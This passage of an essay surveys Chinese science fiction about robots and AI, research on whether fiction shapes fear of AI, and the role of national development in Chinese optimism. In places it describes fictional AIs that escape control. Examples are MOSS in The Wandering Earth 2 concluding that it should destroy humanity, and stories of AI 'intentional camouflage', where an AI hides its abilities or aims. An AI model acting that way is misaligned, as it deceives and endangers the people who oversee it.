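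Late Qing writers also worried about machines, mostly because of jobs. Smith quotes an 1897 article from a Shanghai newspaper about new equipment at a wharf in Hangzhou. Its author feared that lower wages would anger the workers. Smith translates the title, *jiqi shengxing*, as "Rise of the Machines", but the Chinese means roughly that machines are becoming widespread, and the likeness to the title of a *Terminator* film comes from the translation. In Xu Nianci's "New Tales of Mr Braggadocio" (1905), the hero discovers how to generate electricity with his brain and opens a school to teach the method. Brain electricity replaces lamps and telegraphs, many people lose their jobs, and he has to flee to his home town.

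Another story of the period, *A Tale of Moon Colonists* (1904–05), comes closer to the fear of extinction. In it, Chinese exiles tour the world by balloon and eventually reach the Moon. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *China*, the title refers to a fear that the superior civilisation there will conquer the Earth, and that some still more advanced race will conquer the Moon in turn. Many people now fear superintelligence for much the same reason. Chinese readers in 1904 could easily imagine such a conquest without robots, because they had watched more advanced powers seize parts of their coast.

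### Robots as science lessons

After the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, publishers translated a great deal of Soviet science fiction and adopted the Soviet view that such stories should popularise science. Almost everything Chinese authors wrote in the genre until the 1980s was for young readers. According to the critic Wu Dingbo, the characters were usually scientists, whose patriotism and optimism resolved the conflict. The stories were set in a near future that readers could expect to see, and they taught some natural science. A robot uprising would have broken nearly all of these conventions. Authors also had good reason to follow them. The writer Hu Feng spent about 25 years in prison for a report he sent to the Party in the 1950s, which complained about, among other things, the insistence on cheerful subjects.

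Robots in Chinese science fiction of the early 1960s were useful but a little limited. Ruiying Zhang describes several in *Integrating Humans with Machines*. In Xiao Jianheng's "A Strange Robot Dog" (1963), a boy gets a toy dog that learns from experience, becomes fond of its owners and guides lost children home. His uncle, a biophysicist, explains that machines are still machines and cannot match the bodies of humans and animals. In Liu Xingshi's "The Rural Doctor" (1963), a commune's robot doctor makes mistakes in difficult cases, so the heroes fit it with a television that lets human doctors advise it remotely. The villagers grow so attached to the robot that they might refuse to exchange it for a living doctor.

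In 1963, the Chinese magazine Science Pictorial ran a translation of a Soviet story about machine revolt, Anatoly Dneprov's "Siema", in three instalments. In the story, a scientist builds a robot that takes in more and more information and eventually becomes conscious. It studies its creator and then tries to cut him open alive to learn more about higher nervous activity. In 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, the magazine's editors denounced their own decision to publish it. They called the ideas that machines are superior to humans and will dominate them "reactionary" and "anti-scientific", and said these ideas violated Chairman Mao's teaching.

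Mao had already annotated a report on Soviet debates about cybernetics in December 1963. He used the label "reconciliationists" for Soviet thinkers who doubted that machines could think but wanted more research on symbiosis between humans and machines. The Marxist argument was that human thought grows out of labour and social relations, which a computer does not have. Zhang concludes that the critics of "Siema" were defending a definition of thought and were not afraid that intelligent machines would harm people. Anyone who accepted that definition would have considered a robot uprising impossible, as well as politically unwise to write about. The doctrine came from Marx and Mao and owed nothing to the Daoist idea that humans are one part of nature. Zhang calls the Chinese discussion of the time relatively anthropocentric.

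### Robots that cause trouble

Science fiction disappeared from China during the Cultural Revolution. It returned in 1978, and nearly a thousand titles came out in the next five years. The biggest success was Ye Yonglie's *Little Know-It-All Explores the Future*, which sold over three million copies, according to The World of Chinese's *Sci Fi with Socialist Characteristics* (2014). Its hero, a young journalist whom the article compares to Tintin, visits a China without poverty, where artificial suns shine and a robot called Iron Egg does the housework. Xiao Liu's *Information Fantasies* (2013) says that Ye first put the book together in 1961, so its optimism predates the Cultural Revolution.

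Other authors were already writing for adults. Xiao Jianheng moved on from robot dogs to harder problems with robots and cyborgs, according to *Chinese Science Fiction*, a review of Hua Li's history of the period. Wei Yahua went furthest in "A Curious Case" (1981), in which a robot doctor called Fangfang solves more than twenty difficult cases on her first day. When Lin Caihong, the assistant to Fangfang's designer, comes to her with a headache, Fangfang decides to open Lin's skull while Lin is alive, because this would greatly advance neuroscience. Fangfang argues so well that Lin cannot answer her, and Lin jumps out of a window and is badly injured.

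Fangfang does almost exactly what editors had condemned Siema for fifteen years earlier. She also shows how an intelligent machine can be dangerous without hating anyone, since she wants only to advance medicine and has no competing interests that might hold her back. But Wei was probably satirizing people more than machines. At the trial, Lin's father uses the language of the Cultural Revolution to accuse Fangfang of selfishness, and she replies that she has no family, no need of food and no class. Liu connects this with the selfless heroes whom the state had told everyone to imitate. A reader could easily enjoy the satire without thinking about AI at all.

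Wei's most famous robot is an obedient wife. In a future China where most men cannot find a human wife, a scientist chooses Lili, a "traditional Chinese model". She follows his orders so literally that she destroys his research papers, and he decides to divorce her. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Wei Yahua*, authors still had to teach some science, so Wei presented the story as a demonstration of flaws in Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that require robots to protect and obey people. In the sequel, *Dream of a Soft Country* (1982), the scientist tells Lili to educate herself. She reads the history of feminism, decides that he is a chauvinist and demands a divorce. Lili escapes her owner's control, but most readers today would be on her side.

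Critics singled out the stories in 1982 as an attack on Chinese society. The following year the Party began a campaign against "spiritual pollution", and the boom ended abruptly. Liu traces the campaign to a dispute over whether people could be alienated under socialism, as Marx had said they were under capitalism. The veteran Marxist theorist Zhou Yang argued that they could, and Hu Qiaomu, a senior Party ideologist, attacked his argument. The campaign had little to do with robots, but science fiction suffered along with much else. The magazine that became Science Fiction World lost its state funding and survived as almost the only regular outlet for the genre.

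AI researchers of the period also gave science fiction little support. Noema's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition* reports that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence was founded in 1981 as part of an effort to separate the field from pseudoscience and science fiction.

Machines still escaped human control in the few works that did appear. In the 1986 comedy *Dislocation*, an official builds a robot double to attend meetings and banquets for him. The robot develops ideas of its own and a taste for official life, and its maker has to destroy it. In 1989 Liu Cixin, then an engineer at a power station, wrote the novel *China 2185*, which he never officially published, though it later circulated online. In it, a digital copy of a dead man multiplies inside the national computer network and founds a republic that goes to war with the living. The government wins by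 shutting the network down. Officials in Beijing reportedly still count on a similar shutdown if a program goes rogue.

### MOSS, Zeus and the robot roommate

Wu Yan and Feng Zhang, a fellow scholar of the genre who writes as Sanfeng, surveyed this history at an online seminar in November 2020. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* summarises their talks. Wu found that early stories hardly distinguished between computers, robots and artificial intelligence, and portrayed them all as educational and obedient servants. Around 1980, authors and readers began to think about the moral rules machines should follow. Later generations worried about rebellion and "intentional camouflage", in which an AI hides its abilities or aims. Wu said that AI stories had multiplied since 1984 and now often describe competition between humans and the species that come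 after them. The summary gives no titles or dates for the camouflage stories, so we can tell from it that Chinese authors wrote them, but not how early or how often.

Sanfeng concentrated on the previous ten years. He found that authors had followed the change in AI research from hand-written rules to neural networks, and increasingly asked how a mind could emerge from such a network. He wanted them to write about the near future, and the British television series *Black Mirror* had strongly influenced those who did. He also hoped that science fiction could soothe a fearful public, which suggests that he did not think Chinese readers were calm about AI.

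MOSS is probably the most widely seen dangerous AI in Chinese fiction. In the film *The Wandering Earth* (2019), based on a story by Liu Cixin, humanity has fitted the Earth with giant engines to escape a dying sun, and MOSS runs the space station that guides the planet. When Jupiter's gravity captures the Earth, MOSS calculates that the planet is lost and prepares to leave with the station and its store of human embryos. An astronaut stops it by starting a fire with smuggled vodka. At the seminar, the writer Fei Dao used MOSS to ask what values people should teach AI, and suggested that humans and machines might find it extremely hard to trust one another.

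The sequel, *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), is set before the first film. Engineers build a series of increasingly powerful quantum computers, ending with the 550W, and a scientist secretly uses them to give a digital copy of his dead daughter a life. Terrorists attack the space elevator, and a failed plan nearly brings the Moon down on the Earth. In a scene during the credits, the 550W gives its name as MOSS, which is "550W" read upside down. It says that it helped cause these disasters and has concluded that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity.

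This is an AI catastrophe, and MOSS pursues its makers' goal much as Wiener feared a machine would. The film came out at the Chinese New Year holiday and took about four billion yuan (roughly $600 million). The blockbusters that openDemocracy contrasted with *Frankenstein* therefore include one in which a computer tries to exterminate everyone. But the film-makers added MOSS to Liu's original story, and its red camera eye clearly recalls HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

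In Hao Jingfang's "The Island of Humans", from her 2017 collection about people and AI, astronauts return from a long voyage to find that an AI called Zeus arranges everyone's life through brain implants, and some of them resist. Her story "The Question of Love" is about an AI housekeeper and an attack on the household, which *Automated Care in a Domestic Space* describes as unclear. Huang (2024), in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, compares the collection with Asimov's robot stories. Asimov's robots become more human as they develop, because he wanted to show that fear of robots was irrational, whereas Hao's AIs have no bodies or emotions and pursue nonhuman aims. Asimov, the American, is the more reassuring of the two, but he wrote most of his stories long before any AI could hold a conversation.

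The anthology *Artificial Gods* collects fourteen stories about AI by twelve Chinese authors. Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* reports that the stories portray AI both as a powerful destroyer and as an innocent creature. The anthology's editor, Liu Weijia, said many people had considered the threat of AI a groundless worry until 2016, when the program AlphaGo began beating the world's best Go players. In recommending the book, Liu Cixin warned that a civilisation created by AI could be unimaginable.

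The anthology includes Jiang Bo's prize-winning story "The Gate of Machines". In the Beijing Review article *From fiction to reality*, Zhang Yage (2026) describes a work called "The Gate of Machines" as a dark vision in which people merge with machines until the line between them blurs. Zhang dates it to around 2023, but the anthology had appeared by 2020, so he may mean a later edition or a longer version. The theme is close to Jiang Xiaoyuan's fear that merging with machines could be a gentle way for humans to be eliminated. Whether such a merger counts as a catastrophe depends on whether the merged beings still have any say in what happens to them.

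Chinese science fiction also has many gentler robots. Zhang contrasts Jiang's work with *Living With Robots*, a collection that won a Chinese Nebula Award in 2023, whose robot hero, LW31, is warm, clumsy and harmless. In Xia Jia's "Tongtong's Summer", robots help younger people care for their grandparents. Fei Dao, who doubted at the seminar that humans and AI could trust each other, also wrote a gentle fable about a king's robot. In *Storytelling Robot* (China Books Review, 2025), the robot runs out of tales and has to learn to make them up, and its first attempt is nonsense. Chen Qiufan's AI stories fall in between. Zhao, in *Scientific Reflection and Soul Saving in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that they focus on what happens to human nature under AI's influence and say little about the threat from AI itself.

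### Which claim survives

Machine revolts have appeared in Chinese science fiction for decades, contrary to the claim that it has none. *Dislocation*, *China 2185* and *The Wandering Earth 2* each depict one.

The claim that revolts are rarer than in American fiction is very likely true of the years from 1949 to 1978, when authors wrote mainly for children and had to be cheerful. It may still be true, since Conn and other specialists have read far more of this fiction than most people who argue about it, but nobody seems to have counted the stories. Researchers could take every AI story from Science Fiction World and from an American magazine over the same twenty years, and have readers record whether a machine harms people, whether it does so against its makers' wishes, and whether humans regain control. They should separate stories in which machines cause harm from stories in which people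 misuse machines. Chinese authors wrote many stories about misuse around 1980, with villains who drive people mad using ultrasonic waves or digital music.

The best-supported claim is that Chinese stories of revolt had less influence, at least until 2019. Ye's hopeful book sold millions of copies, while Liu's tale of digital rebellion had no official publisher. But Chinese audiences also saw dangerous machines in foreign films. Around 1980 they could watch the American film *Futureworld*, in which a robot theme park secretly replaces powerful visitors with duplicates, and they later saw the *Terminator* films. Since *The Wandering Earth* came out in 2019, it has been hard to argue that China has no famous dangerous machine of its own.

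Chinese readers also have very popular stories about human extinction caused by something cleverer. In Liu's *Three-Body Problem* trilogy, the first Chinese science fiction to reach a mass adult readership, an advanced alien civilisation sets out to take the Earth. The books describe the universe as a dark forest, in which any civilisation that reveals itself risks destruction, so the wise ones keep quiet. *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence*, an essay in a volume on AI and China, extends Liu's picture from aliens to intelligence in general and locates intelligence in the gap between what a creature thinks and what it communicates. A reader of the trilogy can easily imagine an AI that hides its abilities in the same way. So if Chinese readers are calm about superhuman machines, the reason isn't that their novelists portray superior beings as kind.

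### How politics and money shaped the stories

In Chinese fiction, robots served tea in 1905, taught science in 1963, threatened to dissect a patient in 1981 and almost vanished after 1983. Inherited ideas about nature cannot have changed much over those years, but the Party's demands on writers changed several times. Politics explains the shortage of dangerous machines in fiction from 1949 to 1983 better than any traditional outlook does.

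Politics still matters, though writers now rarely go to prison for science fiction. Publishers need official approval, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that the authorities usually keep awkward books off the mainland market. The novelist Han Song works as a journalist for the state, yet much of his fiction is unavailable on the mainland. Low pay also makes some authors wary of writing dystopias. In 2020, guidance from the China Film Administration and the national science association called for science fiction films that spread scientific ideas and promote the spirit of scientists. Hua Li told Domino Theory that official displays, such as the robots that danced in the 2025 Spring Festival television gala, encourage authors to write positively about robots.

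Commercial interests often have the same effect. Conn thinks that much recent Chinese science fiction makes technology companies' products seem normal, even when it criticises them. Her example is *AI 2041*, which Chen Qiufan wrote with Kai-Fu Lee, an investor with large stakes in the kinds of technology it describes. But darker fiction has also sold. *Displaced Fantasy*, a study of pulp science fiction from the early reform years, argues that these stories were shaped by a new consumer economy and readers' need to release their anxieties, as well as by Party control.

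*The Wandering Earth 2*, in which a machine threatens all of humanity, reached cinemas three years after the film guidance, so the pressure to be positive clearly has limits. Such a machine offends no particular official, and the film's heroic scientists and enormous feats of engineering satisfy the guidance. Wei's story about a robot wife was riskier, although the robot hurt nobody, because critics recognised Chinese society in her marriage. Censorship of social criticism may therefore have suppressed stories about robots as oppressed servants more than those about robots as exterminators.

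A comparison with Taiwan could help separate the effects of politics from those of a shared cultural outlook. Taiwanese authors share much of the mainland's literary inheritance, and the Taiwanese magazine Mirage published work that mainland editors would not. If machine revolts were about as common in Taiwanese stories of the 1990s as in American ones, and rarer on the mainland, politics would be the likely reason. If they were rare in both Taiwan and the mainland, the case for a shared outlook would be stronger.

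### What foreign readers see

People who cannot read Chinese know this fiction through a small selection. Vector's *Accelerated History* (2021), which reviews most of the collections translated into English in the previous decade, lists seven, two of them edited by Ken Liu. Liu also translated the first volume of *The Three-Body Problem* and assembled the anthology *Invisible Planets* from more than forty of his own translations of short fiction. A reviewer quoted in Facts and Details' *Reincarnated Giant and Invisible Planets* found whimsy throughout the anthology. Because these selections partly reflect Liu's taste, they are not a reliable guide to how often robots rebel in Chinese science fiction.

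The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction identifies another bias, which is that foreign critics are drawn to books that have annoyed the authorities. Several of the works that represent Chinese science fiction abroad are unavailable in China, while stories that supported the Party are almost unknown in English. These include Ye Yonglie's tales of a scientific detective, which had a print run of eight million as comic books. Suoranta's *Chinese Science Fiction during the Post-Mao Cultural Thaw* adds that English-language scholars have paid little attention to the genre's boom around 1980.

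These biases probably work in opposite directions. A preference for whimsy makes robots in Chinese fiction look gentler than they are, while a preference for banned books makes the fiction look gloomier about technology than the stories most people read. A foreign reader could therefore find translated books to support the belief that the robots never rebel, or that every Chinese author is secretly a dissident.

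Chinese authors sometimes adapt to what foreigners expect. Huang argues that "Chinese-style science fiction", a label that magazines apply to stories with traditional Chinese elements, defines such work by its exotic difference from a Western norm. Several authors at the 2020 seminar disliked the search for a national essence. Xia Jia said there was no essential "Chineseness", only the particular experience of China's modernisation, and Chen Qiufan admitted that his generation had started by imitating Western writers. If a critic picks the stories that feel most Chinese and then finds that they treat machines in a distinctively Chinese way, the finding mostly reflects how the critic chose the stories.

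## Whether fiction changes what people fear

Fiction can explain Chinese calm about AI only if stories change what people believe about real machines. Writers on AI and culture often assume they do. Nummi (2022), for example, holds in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* that stories about AI influence attitudes and policy, and then interprets two Chinese stories. Interpretation is a reasonable way to study literature, but it cannot show what readers came to believe. Researchers who have questioned audiences, nearly all of them in the West, have mostly found small effects, and their findings differ on the direction.

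### How a story could reach a belief

Fiction may make AI catastrophe seem more likely by giving people a vivid example to remember. People tend to judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind, and a film supplies a more vivid one than a research paper does. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half after. Fifty brought up science fiction without being asked. One student said he had never seen *The Terminator*, "and even I am influenced by it".

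The interviewers asked the students separately what they could imagine and what they expected, and the answers were very different. Most students thought the films exaggerated something real, and placed such disasters one or two hundred years away. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic. A few disliked its gloom so much that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also suspect that people may dismiss real dangers because they sound like the plot of a film, so *The Terminator* could make people calmer. The sample is small, but the answers show that people can imagine a robot war in detail without fearing one.

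Stories can also supply words for public debate. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots", and journalists illustrate the subject with pictures of Terminators. Carpenter studied this in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* by interviewing leading campaigners and attending their events. These words could influence people who never watch science fiction.

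Fiction could also work by a third route, influencing a few readers who later found organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called MIRI, has written that he took up the idea of superhuman intelligence as a teenager, after reading a collection by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If this is the main route, it might explain why America has more organisations that warn of extinction, but not what the public thinks in either country. Fiction can also win support for AI. Xu Yingjin, the Fudan philosopher who complained about science-fiction films, grants that they made AI better known and so indirectly brought it more commercial and official support. The evidence that fiction works through founders is mostly anecdotal, and a founder who credits fiction might have found the same idea elsewhere.

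### What experiments have found

People choose their own films, so a survey of film fans cannot easily separate a film's effect from its audience's tastes. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment by randomly assigning people to films.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came fairly close to testing this in a study they described on Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which of several hit films and series they had seen. A random half answered the film questions first, as a reminder of the films. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed opinions. Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference in the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so if they had just been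 reminded of it. The summary gives no effect sizes.

This is good evidence against the idea that campaigners frighten the public with a label. It is weaker evidence about films, because both halves of the sample had been exposed to the same films for years, and the experiment changed only whether people had just been reminded of them. The researchers assigned the reminder at random, but the fans' greater opposition is a correlation.

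The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some participants a whole film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and showed others a control film. Those who saw the robot film understood humanoid robots more clearly afterwards. People with a clearer understanding felt that such robots were more relevant to them, and those who felt this tended to be more willing to deal with them. Only the gain in understanding was a direct result of the random assignment. The experiment suggests that a story can make a strange technology more familiar, which might reduce fear, but the researchers did not ask about machines escaping control.

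*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which James Bingaman and colleagues combined pictures with arguments. Some participants read about AI as social progress, and others read about it as a Pandora's box of dangers. The pictures showed either benign helper robots or film villains such as Skynet, the defence system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Support for AI was lowest when the frightening account appeared with a villain and highest when the hopeful account appeared with a helper. The effect of a menacing image therefore seems to depend partly on what people are told along with it.

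Experiments with Chinese participants are hard to find. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes three studies in China in which science fiction increased people's identification with all humanity. Stories can evidently change some attitudes there. But these studies did not measure fear of AI, and someone who identifies more with humanity might care more about its extinction without thinking it more likely.

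### What viewers have in common

Brewer and colleagues also surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later, measuring support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. After they allowed for people's earlier attitudes and background, those who watched science fiction nearly every day had become about 0.06 points more supportive than those who rarely watched it. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.12 to +0.24, and even the lowest figure would be a small effect. By comparison, people who followed technology news daily had become 0.3 points more supportive than those who rarely followed it.

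Six months is a short time, though. If a film frightened someone at age ten, it would already have affected their first answers. Viewing had no significant relation to those answers either, but they measured support for AI, which people can give or withhold for many reasons unrelated to extinction. The researchers also asked what first came to mind when people thought of AI. Eleven percent mentioned science fiction, and only 35 of 1,936 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet.

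Several surveys have found that people who know more film robots are less uneasy about real ones. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen. Those who had seen more had fewer negative attitudes towards robots (a correlation of −0.28, so the number of films accounted for about 8 percent of the variation). Seeing *The Terminator* was not by itself significantly associated with attitudes. Nearly half of the respondents were attending a London screening of *Blade Runner*, so the sample was not typical. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, found a similar pattern among 379 older adults with an average age of 66. Those who recalled more film robots were less anxious about robots. The Terminator was among the robots recalled most often, according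 to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*.

Yet in a nationally representative sample of 1,541 Americans, people exposed to more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The results may conflict because the questions were about different kinds of robots, and one that helps around the house is less alarming than an autonomous one. Prior interest in technology may also explain the conflict. Riek and colleagues point out that science-fiction fans probably had this interest to begin with, and it can lead to enthusiasm or to worry.

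People's fear of AI might depend more on whether they find films about it realistic than on whether they have seen them. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. Those who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Among people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 24 percent thought a takeover possible, compared with 19 percent of those who thought the portrayals unrealistic. The researchers report a significant relationship, but a five-point difference between groups of 455 and 175 could easily be due to chance, and their test may have included the many respondents with no view on realism. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also considerably more optimistic about AI's future.

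Reviewers of this research disagree. Ma'rof (2024) reviewed nine studies and argues that negative stereotypes in science fiction contribute to fear of AI. In a Hungarian review, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, Pintér (2026) concludes that the effect is not linear and depends heavily on context. Pintér's conclusion fits the conflicting results better.

### Hollywood's machines in China

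If films cause fear of AI, Hollywood films should have caused some in China. Before 1994, many people there knew recent Hollywood films only from pirated tapes. That year China began to import about ten foreign films a year in return for a share of the box office, and later audiences saw Hollywood films much sooner. *The Matrix Revolutions* opened in China in November 2003, on the same day as in America. In 2015 *Terminator Genisys* took about $113 million in Chinese cinemas, compared with about $90 million in the United States and Canada. *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI meant to keep the peace sets out to exterminate humanity, took about $240 million in China the same year.

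These figures make the audience sound larger than it was. At the average Chinese ticket price in 2015, about 35 yuan, *Terminator Genisys* sold roughly 20 million tickets, enough for 1.5 percent of the population. The North American figure was about 3 percent. Television, streaming and piracy added many more viewers in China, but nobody seems to have counted them. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports that only 19 percent of respondents to a 2016 CBS survey in America had seen none of several AI films.

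A defender of the fiction explanation could therefore reply that the Chinese public has seen fewer of these films, but this would not account for much of the gap in worry unless the films had a very large effect. Suppose that seeing at least one such film makes ten more people in every hundred fear extinction, a generous assumption given the studies above. If 81 percent of Americans and 41 percent of Chinese people had seen one, the films would produce a gap of only four percentage points. Lower exposure also does little to explain why most of the Beijing students, who grew up in the 2000s and 2010s with easy access to Hollywood films, did not think AI could threaten humanity.

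Another reply is that Chinese audiences understand the films differently. They might see Skynet as a folly of the American military, or as no more real than the demons in *Journey to the West*. Vicsek and Pinter cite cross-national research that found Western influence on ideas about AI around the world, but more distinctive local ideas in some Asian countries. One of the studies they cite, *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, 2024), covers France, India, Japan and the United States, but not China. If Chinese viewers do understand the films differently, something other than the films must be the reason, so the films don't explain the difference in attitudes.

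A better reply would start from Bingaman's experiment. A frightening film may have little effect on people whose news presents AI as progress, and more effect on people who also hear scientists warn of extinction. There is some evidence that news matters in China. In a national online survey of 738 people there, heavier users of television and WeChat saw more benefit in AI, while newspaper readers saw less. The newspaper result counts against the view that all official media have the same effect. This version of the explanation also relies more on journalists and censors than on novelists, and would be hard to call cultural.

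The defender could also argue that people keep the fears they learned from the first stories they heard as children. In that case, Chinese people who first saw *The Terminator* at ten should be more afraid of AI than those who first saw it at forty. A pollster could check this by asking people when they first saw such a film.

### When writers follow the public

Film-makers who want an audience have good reason to choose villains people already fear. PopMatters' *Is A.I. the New Other?* connects the invaders in the 1953 film *The War of the Worlds* with fear of Communism, and describes robots as replacing aliens in more recent films. Writers also borrow from scientists. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film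 that made the computer HAL famous.

A resemblance between people's fears and film plots is therefore weak evidence that films shaped those fears. *Great Expectations?* notes that people worry about robots replacing humans or escaping control, all of which match typical science-fiction scenarios. The match would be just as close if writers had based their stories on existing worries. After her surveys on autonomous weapons, Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

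The same could be true of gentle robots in China. If readers were already calm about machines, writers who wanted to frighten them would have chosen another subject, and that calm would explain the shortage of robot uprisings. Fiction and fear could also influence each other. The American panel cannot settle this, because Brewer and colleagues measured science-fiction viewing only in the first survey. A second measurement would have shown whether worried people later watched more of it.

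### A more decisive study

Researchers could recruit comparable people in China and the United States and randomly assign them to watch *The Wandering Earth 2*, a film with a friendly robot, or a disaster film without any AI. Including the disaster film would help them separate the effect of a machine villain from that of general gloom. Participants would estimate the likelihood of extinction or a permanent loss of control before and after the film, and again some months later, because Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that the persuasive effects of fictional stories increase over time. To detect a rise from 17 to 22 percent in the share who see a threat, the researchers would need about 1,000 people per film in each country.

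The researchers should add a group that reads alarming non-fiction, as in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment that included a "Doomsday" set of articles about severe risks from AI. If the articles changed people's answers and the films did not, the films would probably be a weak influence. If neither did, the experiment might just be too insensitive to detect an effect. The researchers should also record what participants had seen before. *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, a study of Chinese people in Hong Kong, offers a model. It measured how often people had been exposed to AI, how the exposure felt and how immersed they were.

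Showing people one film in an experiment cannot reproduce the effect of growing up with many. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose immersive experiments that place people in different simulated futures, but they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the results would carry over to real life. A natural experiment might do better. *The Wandering Earth 2* came out during a holiday week, when bad weather in some cities probably sent more people to the cinema. If researchers had surveyed residents of many cities about AI before and after that week, they could have checked whether fear rose most where the weather had increased cinema attendance.

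## Technological optimism, national development and the fear of falling behind

People get only a small part of what they know about technology from films and novels. In China, they have also learned about it at school, from official announcements, and from forty years of buying things their parents could not have owned. Writers who attribute Chinese calm about AI to the country's development draw on all of these experiences, and often don't distinguish between cultural, economic and political causes.

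They also tend to merge two beliefs, developmentalism and techno-optimism. Developmentalism is the belief that economic and technological growth is the nation's top priority and is worth its downsides. Techno-optimism is the expectation that new technology will do more good than harm. A person can hold the first without the second, as the brain scientist Lin Longnian seemed to in the 2017 Shanghai debate.

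### The century of humiliation

Chinese schools teach the years from 1839, when the First Opium War began, to the Communist victory in 1949 as the "century of humiliation". According to Qian's essay for Asterisk, *Boarding China's Last Bus* (2026), the core of the lesson is that the late Qing government closed the country to the outside world, missed the industrial revolution, and then lost wars to the Europeans and the Japanese. Children also learn a maxim, *luohou jiu yao aida* (落后就要挨打), "those who fall behind get beaten".

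Selina Xu, who leads China and AI policy research for former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, applies this history to AI in her essay *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, published in The Ideas Letter. In her account, ordinary Chinese people remember that their country was slow to industrialise and that foreign powers plundered it, and they conclude that a nation must master technology or fall to others who have. She bases this on her travels and conversations, not on a survey.

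This cause is cultural, since people inherit the story rather than living through the events, but it isn't ancient or wholly Chinese. Qian traces the maxim to a remark by Stalin in 1931, which Mao adapted in 1956. Officials also decide what goes into history lessons. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School finds the same conviction in Kang Youwei, the late Qing reformer who looked forward to robot servants. Many of Kang's contemporaries blamed China's weakness on its culture. Kang attributed the gap between Europe and China to industry, machinery and navies and said it "has nothing to do with philosophy", so he would probably have rejected attempts to explain Chinese views of technology by quoting Zhuangzi.

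The maxim gives people a reason to build AI quickly, but no reason to think it safe. Jiang Xiaoyuan more or less accepted Lin's version of it while still fearing that AI would destroy humanity. Fear of falling behind therefore explains opposition to a worldwide pause much better than it explains doubt that AI could threaten humanity. The history could even make people more afraid of AI, because it is about what happens when a more capable power meets a less capable one. The maxim might still reduce fear indirectly, because people who think their country has no choice about building something have a motive not to dwell on its dangers. This is plausible, but none of these writers tests it.

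### Technology and rising incomes

Bequelin estimates that the Chinese economy grew roughly a hundredfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s, and that output per person grew nearly fiftyfold. New technology spread as people became richer. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 but had 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025, about six times the European Union's total in 2023. Many people went from cash to paying by phone without ever having a bank card. Xu met successful technology entrepreneurs who remembered eating meat only once a year.

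ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, a June 2026 study by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, includes an interview with Wang Hanyang, a writer who once ran an AI company. Wang, speaking from a town in Yunnan that a new highway had reached only a few years before, said people in China "truly believe" that technology is good. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* attributes Chinese acceptance of AI to people's experience of such visible improvements.

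This cause is economic, and it probably accounts for much of the optimism about AI products, since people who have watched one new technology after another make life easier will expect the same of the next. It might also lower worry about catastrophe. Jason Tong, a retired IT engineer in Shanghai who uses an AI service to monitor his blood glucose, told Fortune (2026) that AI will spread just as trains replaced carriages. People who think of AI this way are unlikely to imagine it resisting human control, so the comparison can calm them even if it is wrong.

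The timing fits less well. Chinese optimism in the Ipsos surveys kept rising between 2022 and 2025, while property prices fell and jobs became harder to find. A Bloomberg study of about ten million online job advertisements from July 2021 to June 2025 found that vacancies had halved, according to The Insider's *В Китае с 2021 года число вакансий в профессиях, уязвимых для ИИ*, a Russian summary. If people liked AI because life was getting better, their enthusiasm should have levelled off. Perhaps forty years of improvement still influence people more than the four bad years since, or perhaps people hope, as Beijing does, that AI will bring the growth back.

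The explanation is also weaker for young people, who have seen less of the improvement. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, attributes that difference to economic outlook and job prospects. But youth unemployment in China reached almost 19 percent in the summer of 2026, so prospects there are hardly reassuring. Young people in both countries may compare their lives with their parents' and reach different conclusions, but that comparison would not be a judgement about AI.

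### Official plans for AI

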